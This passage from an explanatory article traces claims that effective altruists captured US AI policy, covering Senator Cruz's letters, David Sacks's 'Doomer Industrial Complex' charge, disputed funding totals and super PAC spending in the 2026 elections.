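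Some of the details in the letter were also out of date. Cruz wrote that Matheny "is" a member of the Anthropic trust that helps choose the company's directors, though his term had ended nine months earlier. Cruz also cited Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND, as a link to OpenAI, while acknowledging that she had left its board the previous November. She was one of the directors who dismissed Altman, and she lost her seat when he returned. If anything, that episode suggested that RAND's relationship with OpenAI had gone badly. Cruz's figure of $16 million for Open Philanthropy's AI grants to RAND in 2023 was correct.

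The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists Senator Cruz's five requests to RAND. The most useful was for a list of every meeting between RAND and federal employees from June to October 2023, the months before Biden signed the order. With that list and the drafts, one could have found out how much RAND contributed. The last request was for all documents and research RAND had given the federal government since January 2021. Because RAND works mainly for federal agencies, that would be most of its output. RAND had two weeks to comply, and no reply appears to be public.

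### Foreign influence and a privacy group

Two months later, on 21 November 2024, Cruz wrote to the Justice Department about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that he thought might have broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act, according to FedScoop. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the government. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) reproduces his argument.

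Cruz had good evidence that GovAI was politically active. It had commented on proposed federal policies and spoken at one of Senator Schumer's AI forums, and its staff had lobbied in Washington. He had less evidence that anyone abroad was directing this work. He pointed to GovAI's British leadership, its research with Britain's AI Safety Institute and a conference the two were holding in San Francisco. He also wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among AI's risks. The critics in Politico did not think the AI safety field cared about those problems.

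GovAI still worked on American policy after the letter. In November 2026, GovAI (2026) announced that it had opened a permanent office in Washington and hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens.

After Republicans won control of the Senate, Cruz became the committee's chairman and made a similar accusation of censorship against an organisation outside effective altruism. In April 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* announced an inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum. Cruz accused the group of using federal grants to promote left-wing state AI laws that would police speech and build diversity principles into AI code. The group worked on privacy and discrimination, the subjects that effective altruists had supposedly crowded out.

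### Matheny, Sacks and the Pentagon

The movement returned to the centre of the story in September 2025, when Fox News presented Matheny as a possible obstacle to President Trump's plans for AI. It quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official, who said Matheny had set out to "explicitly infiltrate" government and think tanks with a doomsayer's philosophy. The main evidence was the 2017 speech in which he had encouraged effective altruists to take government jobs. He did talk about gaining influence, but a speech recommending public service is weak evidence of an organised infiltration. RAND replied that existential threat was "not the lens" through which it approached AI, and that much of its current work supported parts of Trump's AI Action Plan.

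David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "sophisticated regulatory capture" in October 2025. The following month he made a broader charge, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". His source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports her estimate that these donors had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing the risk. Sacks called it "propaganda money", though much of it had paid for technical research that few members of the public ever see.

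Sacks cited opinion polls as evidence that the propaganda had worked. In China, 83% of people thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, but in the United States only 39% did. That gap cannot show what the donors' money achieved, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including economic growth and press freedom. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, suggested a better test to Roytburg. If the donors had manufactured the public's fears, people should mostly fear what the donors fear, but he thought they worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs.

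That reply is weaker now than in 2025. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll appeared during the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes that campaign as casting the movement as the enemy.

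The campaign followed public calls by Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others for slower AI development. Trump called the danger a hoax and compared it to the investigation of his links with Russia. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military, and Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, called the ideology "pretty dystopian". Forlini thinks opponents of regulation attack the movement to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. Altman's part in the warnings makes that strategy difficult, because he is not an obvious ally of the movement after the events of November 2023.

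Other writers were making the charge about patriotism that summer. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, published in July 2026, argues that the philosophy treats love of one's own family as a defect because it gives every being an equal moral claim. In August the same outlet described the movement as asking Americans to "care less about america". Many effective altruists do give weight to the interests of people in other countries, so this is at least an objection to something they believe. The objection has little bearing on AI risk, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill Americans too.

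*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in October in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Some groups in the field were campaigning publicly by 2026. But in 2023 and 2024, people in the field were complaining that its main funders would not pay for such campaigns, which is hard to reconcile with a plan going back years.

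### How the sums grew

Bordelon had listed six grants worth about $121 million. Later accounts gave much larger figures, mainly because they counted different things.

| Account | Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bordelon, 2023 | About $121 million | Six grants to four recipients |
| Weiss-Blatt, reported by Roytburg in 2025 | More than $1 billion | Several donors' spending on existential risk from AI |
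| Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* | $5.9 billion | Money that a wider group of donors had already given |
| Same report | $43 billion | The same money plus $37.8 billion in pledges |
| Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) | Well over $100 billion | What people with OpenAI and Anthropic shares might give after the companies go public |

About 86% of the $43 billion reported by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, is pledged money that had not yet been given away. The largest part of the rest is $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving. That is close to everything Coefficient Giving said it had directed since 2014, so the $3.9 billion must include grants for malaria nets and farm-animal welfare. In its summary, the group says the money flows into "left-of-center causes" and a regulatory agenda aimed at the Trump administration.

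In the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti said the network had spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", but the summary puts political giving at $611 million, about a tenth of that. In the summary, 99.8% is the share of the whole donor group's political giving that went to Democrats, but the press release applies the figure to giving by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The New York Post then described the $611 million as covering AI safety organisations as well as candidates.

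*The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, criticises both the report and the Post's story. It notes that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, a group to which Trump gave $1 million. The Post quoted Nathan Leamer of Build American AI on an "ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" without telling readers who paid for his organisation. That was a serious omission in a story about hidden money, because Build American AI belongs to Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict AI regulation. The network's donors include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

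Still, the Bull Moose Project was right that people connected with Anthropic would soon have a lot of money to give, and that many of them favour Democrats. The group also complained in its summary that the network had begun to copy California's SB 53 in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. All five states had Republican governors, which suggests that the law appealed to some conservatives too.

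### The claim in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future used parts of both versions of the capture claim. While Leamer attacked doomers, the network spent heavily against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a campaign appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the network's advertisements accused him of secretly working for the AI industry and used the word "doomer" with voters who had never heard it. The writer openly supports Bores and mocks the advertisements. If this description is right, donors from the AI industry were accusing Bores of working for the industry because he wanted to regulate it.

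According to Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, Leading the Future spent $8 million in the race. Groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent more than $18 million supporting Bores, but he lost the June primary. About $12 million of that came from Public First Action, a network with ties to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises figures from The Intercept, adds that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

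By late October, the AI groups had changed tactics after a backlash from both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026). Leading the Future then lost all three competitive general-election races it chose, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026). Its rival Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats on election night, and most of Public First's Republican candidates also lost. The results are therefore weak evidence of voters' views on AI safety, and even weaker evidence of their views on effective altruism.

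Gage also reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action. An AI company was now openly paying for election campaigns in favour of AI regulation, so the industry version of the claim had a much better example than in 2023. But this example covers only part of the industry, since OpenAI's president was helping to finance the other side.

### Capture as a charge from the left and from within

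Some critics on the left don't distinguish between the two sides. A Common Dreams article by a member of the Guardrails campaign treats both OpenAI and Anthropic as "Big AI" and counts 234 lobbyists working on AI for them and other technology companies. The article describes the danger as companies writing the rules themselves, whatever they believe about the risk of human extinction.

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) reverses the original accusation, presenting effective altruists as captured by the industry. The essay appeared in the AI safety publication AI Frontiers on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Williams thinks the movement's ties to the companies and its tolerance for a future run by AI disqualify it from leading the opposition, and that humanists should lead instead.

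This worry may soon affect the law. In a LessWrong post, *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) describes draft terms he heard from people working on federal AI bills to license independent evaluators. One term would bar evaluators that take money from funders affiliated with AI companies, and another would require evaluators to be for-profit. He fears such conditions could exclude METR and Apollo, two established nonprofits that test advanced models. His account is second-hand, and the terms could easily change. A ban on money tied to the companies would address a real conflict of interest, particularly now that so many future donors own Anthropic shares. But if evaluators also had to be businesses, many would probably depend on fees from the companies whose models they were testing.
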